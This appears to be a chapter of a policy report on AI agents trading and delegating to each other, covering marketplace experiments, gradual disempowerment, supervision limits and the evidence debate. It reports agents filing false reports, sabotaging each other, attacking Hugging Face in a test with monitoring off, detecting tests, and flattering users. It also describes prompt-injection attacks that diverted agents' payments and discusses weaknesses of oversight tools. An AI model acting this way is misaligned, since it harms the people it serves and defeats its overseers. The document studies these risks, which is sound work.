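Bansal and colleagues, at Microsoft and Arizona State University, built a simulated marketplace to see how well agents shop. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, and businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 and 300. All the customers and businesses were invented.

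The researchers calculated a customer's gain as the value of getting everything requested, minus the price paid. They set that value at twice the average price of the items. If a dish costs $11 on average, its value is $22, so a customer who requested outdoor seating and pays $10 for the dish at a restaurant that has it gains $12. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the order is worth nothing to the customer, who loses the $10.

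When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse with an ordinary search, and longer lists of results led to worse choices. In a large restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, so agents won't necessarily deliver the savings that could come from asking twenty brokers.

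The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that arriving first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage. So a broker that quotes €890 within a second could beat one that quotes €800 five seconds later, and brokers would have more reason to invest in speed than in cheaper transport.

A marketplace could reduce this advantage by holding all offers for a minute and showing them together. The leading models showed little preference for any position in a list of search results, so they might compare simultaneous offers fairly. But a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third of three identical restaurants 57.1% of the time, so a simultaneous list would not help every user.

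Some models were also much easier to mislead than others. The researchers let businesses add false awards, invented reviews or disguised commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but disguised commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Newer models may resist better than these 2025 ones, but a person using an old or cheap agent could still lose money even when most others in the market are safe.

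### Bargaining with a weaker agent

The agents within each of those simulated markets appear to have all run on the same model, so strong agents did not bargain with weak ones. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining between strong and weak agents with real people and goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated for a week without consulting them.

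Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus versions, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People with weaker agents got worse terms. Those with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

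The participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. If customers cannot tell that their agent bargains badly, they have little reason to switch to a better one.

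Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices once Anthropic controlled for sellers' higher asking prices. This could help people who dislike haggling, since with a good agent they may do as well as pushy users. It would also make the choice of agent more important, and the best agents may cost more.

The experiment was small, the participants were volunteers from one company, and most of the goods were cheap. Many participants enjoyed it, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The price differences might be larger between companies with money at stake, or smaller for standard goods with published prices. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to compete for faster and more capable agents, in what they call "high-frequency negotiation". Even small disadvantages could then add up over many purchases.

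### Putting a boundary around agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues propose designing markets to limit both instability and inequality. They call linked digital markets in which agents trade a "sandbox economy", and define its "permeability" as how easily events inside and outside it affect each other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, as companies connect their agents to ordinary markets.

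They propose instead a deliberate boundary between the agents' market and the ordinary economy. Agents could trade in their own currency, and rules would control its exchange for ordinary money, in some cases with human oversight. If trading in the agents' market went wrong, limits on exchange would slow the spread of losses. Some high-risk industries might first have to test their agents in a closed market.

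Separate currencies could also give users equal bargaining power. In an auction based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work, every user's agent would start with the same amount of currency and bid for shared resources, such as computing time. The result would count as fair if nobody preferred another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

*Virtual Agent Economies* concedes that a fully sealed market would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. This is a serious problem for the shipment, because a separate currency might protect the firm's bank account when the agents' market fails, but it would not provide a truck for the pallet.

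Equal budgets also do not make agents equally effective. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly. Project Deal supports this, since everyone had $100 and Haiku's users still did worse. People without agents would need some other way to take part.

The boundary would also be hard to maintain, because no single company or government controls how permeable the whole economy is. If trading outside is quicker or cheaper, each firm has a reason to leave, even when all firms would be safer inside. The market-wide kill switches that Breeden describes avoid this problem on regulated exchanges, where an authority can already impose rules on everyone. They would not stop agents that trade privately.

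A closed market is more practical for testing, where nobody depends on the goods. Bansal and colleagues have released theirs for others to use, but its agents do not yet learn from earlier rounds. Until they do, researchers cannot use it to test whether agents gradually learn to keep prices high, as the software at German petrol stations may have done.

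## How delegation between AI systems could weaken human control

A firm that waits for a person to approve each deal is at a disadvantage in a market where the fastest offer usually wins. Some researchers think this pressure could gradually shift decisions from people to AI systems across the economy and government, even if nobody intends it and no agent breaks a rule.

### The argument in steps

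Suppose the broker in the shipment example employs staff who approve every quote. A rival lets its agent accept jobs without asking anyone, answers sooner and wins customers, so the broker drops the approvals too. Its staff now read a daily summary written by the agents. After several years, few of them could arrange a truck by phone, and they have less bargaining power because the agents do most of their old work. If the agents then begin to serve the broker badly, returning the work to people means hiring and training them while competitors keep using agents.

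The evidence for each step varies.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Delegating is cheaper and faster | Good for some tasks, such as searching code for flaws, but mixed for teams of agents compared with single agents at equal cost |
| Organisations that keep people in each decision lose to those that do not | Simulated markets that reward speed, but apparently no study of real organisations |
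| People supervise summaries written by agents | Recorded runs in which agents filed false reports, but no count of how many supervisors rely on such reports |
| Skill fades | Studies of doctors and programmers who used AI tools, none of whom supervised a network of agents |
| Bargaining power fades | Mostly theory |
| Reversing course becomes costly | Theory and experience with older technology |

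Competition matters most, because without it an organisation could keep its people and accept the cost. Early offers had an advantage in the simulated marketplace of Bansal and colleagues, and such an advantage would leave little time for a person to approve an offer. But if a marketplace held all offers for an hour, a broker could have a person check its quote without being at a disadvantage. Some customers will also pay for human attention, and the law can require it.

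### The production web

Critch (2021) tells the best-known version of the argument as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt software that advises managers and soon does their jobs, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another, until this "production web" needs nothing from anyone outside it.

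People receive plenty of cheap goods, so courts that judge companies by their effect on consumers find no harm. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

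Critch tells the story three times, with the same ending each time. In one variant, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules and stricter countries give way. Critch calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who wanders off rejoins the others and it hardly matters who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, adds in a comment, posted as tkgilbert, that in these cases the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, explains more than the choices of particular firms.

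If Critch is right, making one company's AI safer may achieve little. A broker that restored human approvals would lose its customers to one without them, and the market would stay as automated as before. He therefore wants both AI systems with better preferences and measures that reduce competitive pressure. But the three variants support robustness less than they seem to, because they all assume that competitive pressure stays strong and that attempts to restrain it fail.

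In the discussion under the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story works only if the AI systems fail their own users. An automated chief executive that truly served its board would explain where things were heading and try to arrange an agreement with other companies. It could also compete hard and still hand the proceeds to its shareholders. Christiano thought that caring about people costs very little in competition. By his rough estimate, someone who saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99% loses about half of their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth simply grows in proportion to saving, the loss is nearer a third.)

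Critch replied that the board would already have told the chief executive to stop checking in. Meetings slow the company down, so the board orders fewer of them. The software warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may discourage them from trying. Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. He points out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 becomes practically zero. The analogy holds only if small errors compound, and a company that corrects some of them would drift much less.

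Christiano did not accept that such software was nearly aligned. He saw a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants as a standard example of misalignment. Carl Shulman, another participant, added that the United States, its allies and China, which by his figures had about 40% of the world's economy, are willing to regulate companies for much smaller reasons than human extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders of the danger. Critch's personal estimate in 2021 was still a 10% or greater chance of extinction this century through a gradual race of this kind, compared with at most about 3% through a takeover by a single system.

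Much of the disagreement depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can find and correct the drift in two days, a rule requiring every company to do so could work. If it takes nearly as much effort as building the system, few companies will do it willingly. In consultancies simulated by Shen and colleagues, agents' objections mostly did not reach the agent that wrote the final proposal, which also gives some reason to doubt that warnings get through.

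### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from companies to society as a whole. Economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, take part and make decisions. As AI systems take over these roles, that need weakens. People lose wages and economic influence, AI systems produce more of the culture, and a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. Voters with little money, for example, may find it harder to stop companies from shaping their country's laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could permanently disempower humanity without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

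The most detailed criticism comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum. It argues that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn money, governments can tax it. AI may produce most of the culture, but people with money still choose what to consume. It is also hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if truthful AI systems were warning them. The notes' rough guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

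Even if this criticism is right, everyone outside the few dozen still faces a serious problem. The criticism also defines the worst outcome narrowly. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says gradual disempowerment is not an existential threat by itself, but only because humanity's potential would technically survive if one billionaire killed almost everyone else and kept control of his AI systems.

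Kulveit and colleagues also expect most AI systems to serve organisations rather than individual people. A ministry's agents could do exactly what the ministry wants while the ministry still serves the public less well than it appears to. In the shipment example, agent B acts for the broker, so even perfect obedience would not help the driver or the broker's own staff.

Honest advice may not be enough either. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies unwise people's wishes does not make them wiser. Someone who prefers not to question a belief, or not to cause trouble at work, can get an assistant that respects this preference until it is too late. The critical notes describe a similar world as an attempt at the strongest case for the theory. In that world, about 20 leading AI companies compete, customers choose assistants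 that play down bad news, and people who insist on truthful ones become a shrinking minority.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues on sociological grounds that the theory counts feedback that makes the problem worse but ignores feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, political movements and public anger. People also act on what they expect, so the belief that AI will soon take over could cause social upheaval before any AI system is able to take over, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. This is a good reason to doubt that human control would decline smoothly and without opposition. It does not show that opposition would succeed, and opposition would probably be weakest where people had already lost their skills and bargaining power.

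### How many agents one person can follow

People who study the control of several robots use a simple estimate called fan-out. If a robot can work alone for a time T before it needs attention, and each intervention takes a time S, one person can handle at most

T/S + 1

robots. An agent that works for 30 minutes and then needs a five-minute review would allow one person to supervise seven. If the agents become ten times faster and need the same review every three minutes, the figure falls to 1.6. Faster agents therefore reduce the number a person can supervise unless the person checks less of the work. The formula is also generous, because it assumes that the agents never need attention at the same time and that switching between them takes no effort.

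Researchers have measured how many machines of other kinds one person can supervise. In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, people redirected simulated missiles in flight, and their performance dropped once they had 16 to direct. There seems to be no comparable figure for agents that run on language models, and any figure would depend on the task, since a person can probably watch more agents that sort photographs than agents that negotiate contracts.

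Adding layers of delegation lets one person oversee more agents but weakens the supervision. One person could oversee 49 subagents through seven orchestrators with seven subagents each, but would then rely on the orchestrators' reports. Lead agents in the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied accepted other agents' claims without checking them. Agreement among agents may not show that they are right, either. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that agents that share a flaw can all reach the same wrong answer with high confidence, and to a human operator this looks as if several agents have checked the work.

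AI agents can also exchange messages faster than anyone can read them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days, to look at them all.

In September 2026, Davenport called on governments to outlaw large swarms of agents because no person can follow what they do. A ban would set a clear limit that inspectors could enforce without judging whether a particular swarm was safe. It would also remove the setting in which the agents that attacked Hugging Face found one another.

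But the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. A company could replace 1,000 small agents with ten that each do 100 times as much and are no easier for a person to follow. It could also split one swarm among several subsidiaries. Nobody can follow every employee of a large bank either, and societies deal with this through audits, limits on authority and personal liability instead of banning large banks. A ban would also rule out useful swarms, such as the one that found security flaws for Anthropic. Limiting what a group of agents may do without approval, and whom its members may contact, would address the danger more directly. These limits would be harder to enforce than a limit on the number of agents, because inspectors would have to examine permissions and messages.

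### Losing the skill to step in

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what researchers now often call the paradox of automation. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle its failures. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice they get, and the failures that remain tend to be the hardest cases. A customs clerk who sees only two unusual forms a month might not ask about batteries in garden lamps, though a clerk who used to fill in 30 forms a day probably would have.

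The clearest recent evidence that relying on AI can erode human skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. It also covered only a few months, and nobody knows whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

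Beginners may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant were not clearly faster, and they scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code, which suggests that the effect also depends on how people use AI. In both studies, people worked closely with one AI tool. Someone supervising many agents would do even less of the work, so the loss of skill could be larger, but no one appears to have measured it.

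In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o mini write 8,356 short scenarios about what could go wrong if AI agents took part in 2,078 real job tasks. Loss of human ability was the theme of 21.3% of the scenarios. In 97% of those, the agent assisted a worker instead of replacing one. About four in five involved people who stopped questioning or checking the agent's work.

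These percentages describe what the model wrote, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as real frequencies. Forty-five workers rated a sample of 450 scenarios 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, but a plausible scenario may still be rare. The study is useful for choosing what to measure, such as whether people still notice an agent's mistakes as well as whether they can still do the task alone.

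### Institutions that work at human speed

Courts, public offices and complaint systems mostly rely on the effort of writing to them to keep the number of cases manageable, though this also shuts out people with valid complaints but little time. An agent removes much of that effort, and an agent with subagents could file a hundred complaints as easily as one.

A small rise in complaints can cause long delays. Suppose an office can handle 100 complaints a day. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals, a complaint takes an average of 1/(100 − a) days to resolve, including the wait, where a is the number that arrive each day. The average is a tenth of a day at 90 complaints a day and a full day at 99. At 110, the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches 2,500 after 250 working days. The office would then be slow for everybody, including people who wrote their own letters.

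There appears to be no documented case of AI agents that delegate to one another overwhelming a court or public office, but simpler automation has come close. In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million public comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had used software to submit over 7.7 million of them. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written ones. People had probably sent most of those reports with the help of a chatbot, so the case shows the effect of easily produced text more than of delegation. The swarm that flooded Anthropic's job queue shows how much faster agents could fill a queue that accepts their requests, although it happened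 in an experiment.

An institution can respond by charging a fee, limiting the number of filings per person or checking identities, but each of these also deters some people with genuine cases. It can also use agents to read what other agents write. This lets it work quickly again, but an official may then see only a summary of the complaints, and a person whose problem fits none of the usual categories may never reach an official. The result would resemble the variant of Critch's story in which the banks automate to keep up.

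Courts have less room to speed up. A judge needs time to hear both sides and give reasons that the losing party can challenge, and an automated hearing that took a few seconds would not meaningfully do this. If agents multiply the number of disputes, a government has to pay for more judges, settle more small claims without a hearing, or let people wait.

### What the remedies would cost

**Mandatory decision points** would require a person to approve certain actions. If the broker makes 200 bookings a day and each approval takes three minutes, approving all of them takes ten hours. Requiring approval only for the 10% that are expensive or hard to reverse cuts this to one hour and makes the person more likely to check each one carefully. But agents or their principals can get around a threshold by splitting one €10,000 purchase into ten of €1,000, so the threshold has to apply to the total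 of related actions.

A company that adopts decision points alone also loses business to competitors that don't. A legal requirement removes this disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones. Approval achieves little if the person lacks the time, knowledge or authority to refuse. That person would mainly serve to take the blame, becoming the "moral crumple zone" that Tomašev and colleagues warn about.

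**Keeping some tasks for people** is meant to preserve the skill those approvals depend on. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that a system sometimes give people work it could do itself. Suppose the customs company processes 1,000 forms a day and keeps 2% of them for its clerks. At 15 minutes each, those 20 forms take five hours of paid time. If clerks make mistakes on 4% of forms and the agent on 1%, this also adds an average of 0.6 errors a day.

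That looks acceptable for customs forms but would be harder to justify to a patient whose scan went to the less accurate reader. A random selection would also consist mostly of easy cases, which are poor preparation for a rare failure. Pilots deal with this by practising emergencies in simulators, and clerks could practise on old cases with known mistakes. This avoids harm to customers but takes more work to set up. A company may also hesitate to pay for it, because trained staff can leave for a competitor.

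**AI tools for supervisors** could pick out the actions most worth examining. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and a person has time to examine 50. If those 50 are chosen at random, the person will see one harmful action every two days on average. If a tool selects the 50 most suspicious actions and 40% of them are harmful, the person will see 20 a day.

The other 80 go uncaught, and they may include a whole type of harm that the tool does not detect. This is more likely if the tool runs on the same model as the agents. The supervisor could let the tool fill 40 of the 50 places and fill the other ten at random, which would reduce the expected catch from 20 to about 16 but might reveal what the tool misses. The tool should also link to the original records so that the supervisor can check its account of them. Reading those records takes time and some knowledge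 of the work, so a supervisor who has never filled in a customs form may still have to accept the tool's account.

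## Whether to study these risks in advance or wait for evidence

Training clerks, logging handoffs and limiting what groups of agents may do all cost money now, while many of the harms these measures would prevent have appeared only in experiments or in theory. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2020 about how much to spend on such risks before they cause damage. They are debating two decisions, whether to study a risk early and whether to restrict AI systems early. Most people who want strong evidence before governments restrict anything also want more research.

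### The 2020 exchange

Critch argued for early work in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He expected companies to work hard on getting one AI system to do what one user wants, because a product that ignores its user sells badly. Companies have much less reason to work on harms that arise from interactions among many systems and people, since no single company causes these harms and they mostly affect outsiders.

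In one example from the discussion, a patient gets a huge medical bill because nobody filed an authorisation form. The doctor's office could have sent the form, and the patient could have checked that it had. Each can blame the other, so nobody fixes the process. Responsibility was also split in the lamp shipment fire, where three companies each left the hazard to someone else.

Critch also pointed out that human extinction cannot have happened before, so nobody can wait for a first case before studying the risk. But he did not want researchers to dismiss smaller harms, such as unfair lending. He thought computer scientists had long described only the benefits of their work, and that getting them to discuss any harm made extinction easier to discuss too.

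Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, gave a different reason to start early. He thought most of the useful early work consisted of building "competence, capacity, and credibility", so that experts would be ready to form a plan when one was needed. On this view, a study of agent markets can be worthwhile even if its predictions are wrong, because the researchers will understand the next problem faster.

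The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted much of this but set different priorities. Intent alignment fails when AI systems do not try to do what their users want. Shah had estimated a 10% chance that such failures would cause an existential catastrophe if people worried about the long-term future did nothing to prevent them. He was inclined to consider the risks that Critch and Dafoe described similarly important. Critch thought those risks were far more likely than intent alignment failures to cause extinction. Shah disagreed because he expected that governments, regulators and national security agencies would already be trying to prevent such harms.

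Shah also compared how much an extra researcher could achieve in each field. He estimated that people concerned with these risks were putting 10 to 100 times as much effort into intent alignment as into governance and problems involving many systems, which was a reason to work on the neglected areas. But he expected each unit of work to achieve more in intent alignment, which he saw as a single technical problem with less uncertainty. He also noted that societies had usually handled conflicts between many parties through laws and institutions, without much technical research. He was unsure which field to recommend to someone with technical skills, and leaned towards AI governance for generalists. His argument was about how to divide limited effort, and he did not recommend doing nothing.

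Krueger replied that institutions might not keep pace with rapid technological change. Shah answered that American institutions still supplied water and electricity and had avoided nuclear war. He conceded that climate change counted against his view, though probably less than Krueger thought. Krueger then offered a thought experiment in which everyone wakes up a million times smarter tomorrow. Shah roughly agreed with Krueger's prediction for that case, but said his optimism assumed no such sudden jump.

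Krueger also disagreed with Critch, his co-author. He did not expect commercial incentives to solve even the problem of one system and one user well enough or soon enough. If he was right, the case for moving researchers away from that problem is weaker, even if harms involving many systems are as neglected as Critch said.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980, David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general, and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission that, in the early days of the car, thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

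Agent protocols are still easy to change, so a duty to log handoffs between companies would cost less now than later. But a duty written now might address a minor problem and miss the one that later turns out to matter. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, which in this case might mean a logging rule that expires after three years unless lawmakers renew it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the choice between acting early on AI risks and waiting for more evidence an "evidence dilemma", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes up the same idea. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations, and its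 more than 100 expert contributors include people who disagree about how much evidence policy needs.

Bengio and colleagues judged that empirical evidence on collusion and correlated failures between agents remained limited. They also wrote that models showing behaviour that could undermine human control typically failed in basic ways or were detected. The Hugging Face attack followed five months later. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for that test, so the incident does not show that the judgement was wrong about ordinary use, though it does show how quickly a careful summary of the evidence can become out of date.

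### The case for evidence first

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument against acting on forecasts. It compares AI to electricity and the internet. AI methods may improve quickly, but organisations adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because they have to test the systems, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. This delay gives people time to notice problems and correct them.

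Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better able to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. They also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They oppose measures that make sense only if one particular forecast is right. For example, restricting advanced AI to a few developers might help against a dangerous superintelligence, but the restriction would concentrate power and make society more fragile if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. It could also leave more agents running on the same few models, making correlated failures more likely.

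The figures on delegation partly support waiting for evidence. Companies mostly keep their agents inside their own systems, and trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks. However, slow adoption by ordinary businesses offers little protection against harm that starts inside an AI company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to their developer and were taking part in a test, so the attack did not depend on other businesses adopting them.

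Others who want evidence first differ on how much they require and for which policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote several people whose views they dispute. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to depart from existing rules only once they understand how much risk AI adds to that of other computer systems. Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. A bank regulator could require firms to report incidents under Bommasani's standard, but under Casado's it might have to wait until someone had measured the added risk.

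Findings about AI agents can also become outdated quickly, which is a practical reason to wait. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents and one program, the newer Mythos 5 reached a truce far more often than Sonnet 4.6. A detailed rule based on the older model might have addressed a weakness that had mostly disappeared. But Mythos 5 agents often sabotaged one another before they reached a truce, so waiting for better models would not have solved the whole problem.

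### How waiting can distort the evidence

The main objection to waiting for evidence is that someone has to look for it. Casper, Krueger and colleagues argue that what researchers know about AI risk is biased in several ways, and that a high standard of proof can make the missing evidence harder to collect.

Companies decide what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about writing down dangers, which gives companies another reason not to keep good logs.

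Some harms are much easier to measure than others. A researcher can test in an afternoon whether a model will insult someone, but not whether thousands of agents will gradually change how a welfare office treats its claimants. Policymakers who respond only to measured harm would therefore tend to address the insults first, even if the change at the welfare office is worse.

A clean record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. If each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time (0.9^9). Good results from a few early agent markets would be similarly weak evidence that a large market is safe, and the large market might also behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when someone is testing them, so a clean test result may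 be weak evidence of how they behave in real use.

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the campaigns that tobacco and oil companies ran to delay regulation. They point out that Bommasani's article had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to ask for disclosure, but an argument can be right even if its author profits from it. The same caution applies to companies that ask for early research. Anthropic, for example, sells agents and may benefit from rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

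Their solution distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on large swarms would. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks, document shutdown procedures or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help produce the missing evidence.

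The 15 proposed measures of this kind include registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Critics object that the measures would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Supporters reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this, and that if lawmakers go further because of the information the measures produce, evidence-based policy has worked as intended.

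This seems right for most of the 15 measures, though the burden could be heavier for delegation than they suggest. They have in mind a few large developers filing reports, whereas a rule on handoffs might also affect a broker with ten employees. None of the 15 specifically requires anyone to record what different companies' agents send each other, so the cause of the lamp fire might still be unclear even if all of them were in force.

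California's experience shows that a demand for evidence can lead to process rules as well as to delay. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models, and said that policy had to rest on empirical evidence. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The people who had disagreed about SB 1047 did not all agree on SB 53.

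### Looking for dangerous patterns before a failure

Early research also needs a method that works without data on the failures, since they have not happened yet. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) proposes looking for arrangements of agents that tend to cause trouble in any field.

An analyst starts with a diagram in a notation called Agentology. The notation has different symbols for software that always responds the same way, software that may respond differently each time, and people. Different lines show whether one party informs another, communicates with it or influences it through a shared environment. A second diagram shows the order of events and how later events affect earlier ones.

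The analyst then looks for feedback, using a classification by the researcher Jochen Fromm. The system may settle down if some feedback strengthens a behaviour while other feedback weakens it, but it may run away, as in a nuclear chain reaction, if all the feedback pushes in the same direction. Darius and colleagues treat this one-sided feedback as a likely source of systemic risk.

The truck shortage described earlier fits this pattern because each backup reservation prompts more backup reservations, and nothing counteracts the increase. A fee that rises as trucks become scarce would counteract it, and an analyst could notice that no such fee existed before any firm connected an agent to the booking system.

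Darius and colleagues apply the method to two imagined settings. One is an electricity grid where agents for homes, power companies and countries trade with one another. The other is a welfare system where one office's agent wrongly labels a claimant "high risk". Other offices' agents reuse the label and investigate the claimant more closely. Closer investigation uncovers more violations, which seems to confirm the label. Some claimants stop applying for help, and the system treats this as lower need, so budgets fall.

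The welfare case draws on real scandals, including those over SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, and Australia's Robodebt scheme. These scandals support the claim that automated decisions can harm claimants and damage trust. But the systems did not consist of AI agents delegating to one another, so the spread of a label from agent to agent remains a prediction.

The study derives 17 risks from the two scenarios, the classification and existing research, including herding, echo chambers and agents that leave a system they no longer trust. It states that the list is incomplete, that the diagrams have no precise mathematical meaning and that it does not cover prevention. A diagram can show that a runaway loop is possible, but not how likely it is or how much damage it would do. The method is therefore most useful for deciding what to test, and would be weak grounds for a ban.

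### A simple decision rule

A hypothetical calculation helps show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a harm of size H will occur with probability p unless someone prevents it. Early work costs c₁ and prevents a share e₁ of the harm. Late work costs c₂ and prevents a share e₂, but is needed only if the harm appears.

The expected total cost is c₁ + pH(1 − e₁) with early work and p[c₂ + H(1 − e₂)] with late work. Early work is cheaper overall when

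pH(e₁ − e₂) > c₁ − pc₂

If p is 0.1, H is 1,000, c₁ is 20 and c₂ is 30, the left side is 100 × (e₁ − e₂) and the right side is 17. Early work is then worthwhile if it prevents at least 17 percentage points more of the harm than late work would. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Extra share of harm that early work must prevent |
|---|---|
| None | 17 points |
| Early work costs 5 | 2 points |
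| Late work costs 150 because the technology is entrenched | 5 points |
| The harm is ten times as large | 1.7 points |
| The probability is 2% | 97 points |

The result depends heavily on the probability p, which nobody knows. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI is not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. Critch would reply that there can never be past cases of extinction, and that work begun after it would prevent nothing. Both points have force. Under the rule, a large enough H justifies early work even when p is tiny and entirely speculative, which is a reason to distrust the rule in such cases. But a government that refuses to estimate p still has to choose, and if it waits, it is acting as if p were low or e₂ high.

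Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption and resilient institutions to make late work effective, which means a high e₂. Shah trusts existing governance, which also raises e₂ and may lower p. Krueger expects institutions to fall behind, which lowers e₂. Collingridge argues that c₂ rises as people come to depend on a technology. Dafoe proposes spending money early, mainly to improve the late response, so his proposal does not fit neatly into either option.

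Casper and colleagues want early measures that impose little burden. Their opponents mostly object to restrictions that impose a heavy one, such as a ban that also blocks useful products. Both groups can therefore be right about the policies they have in mind.

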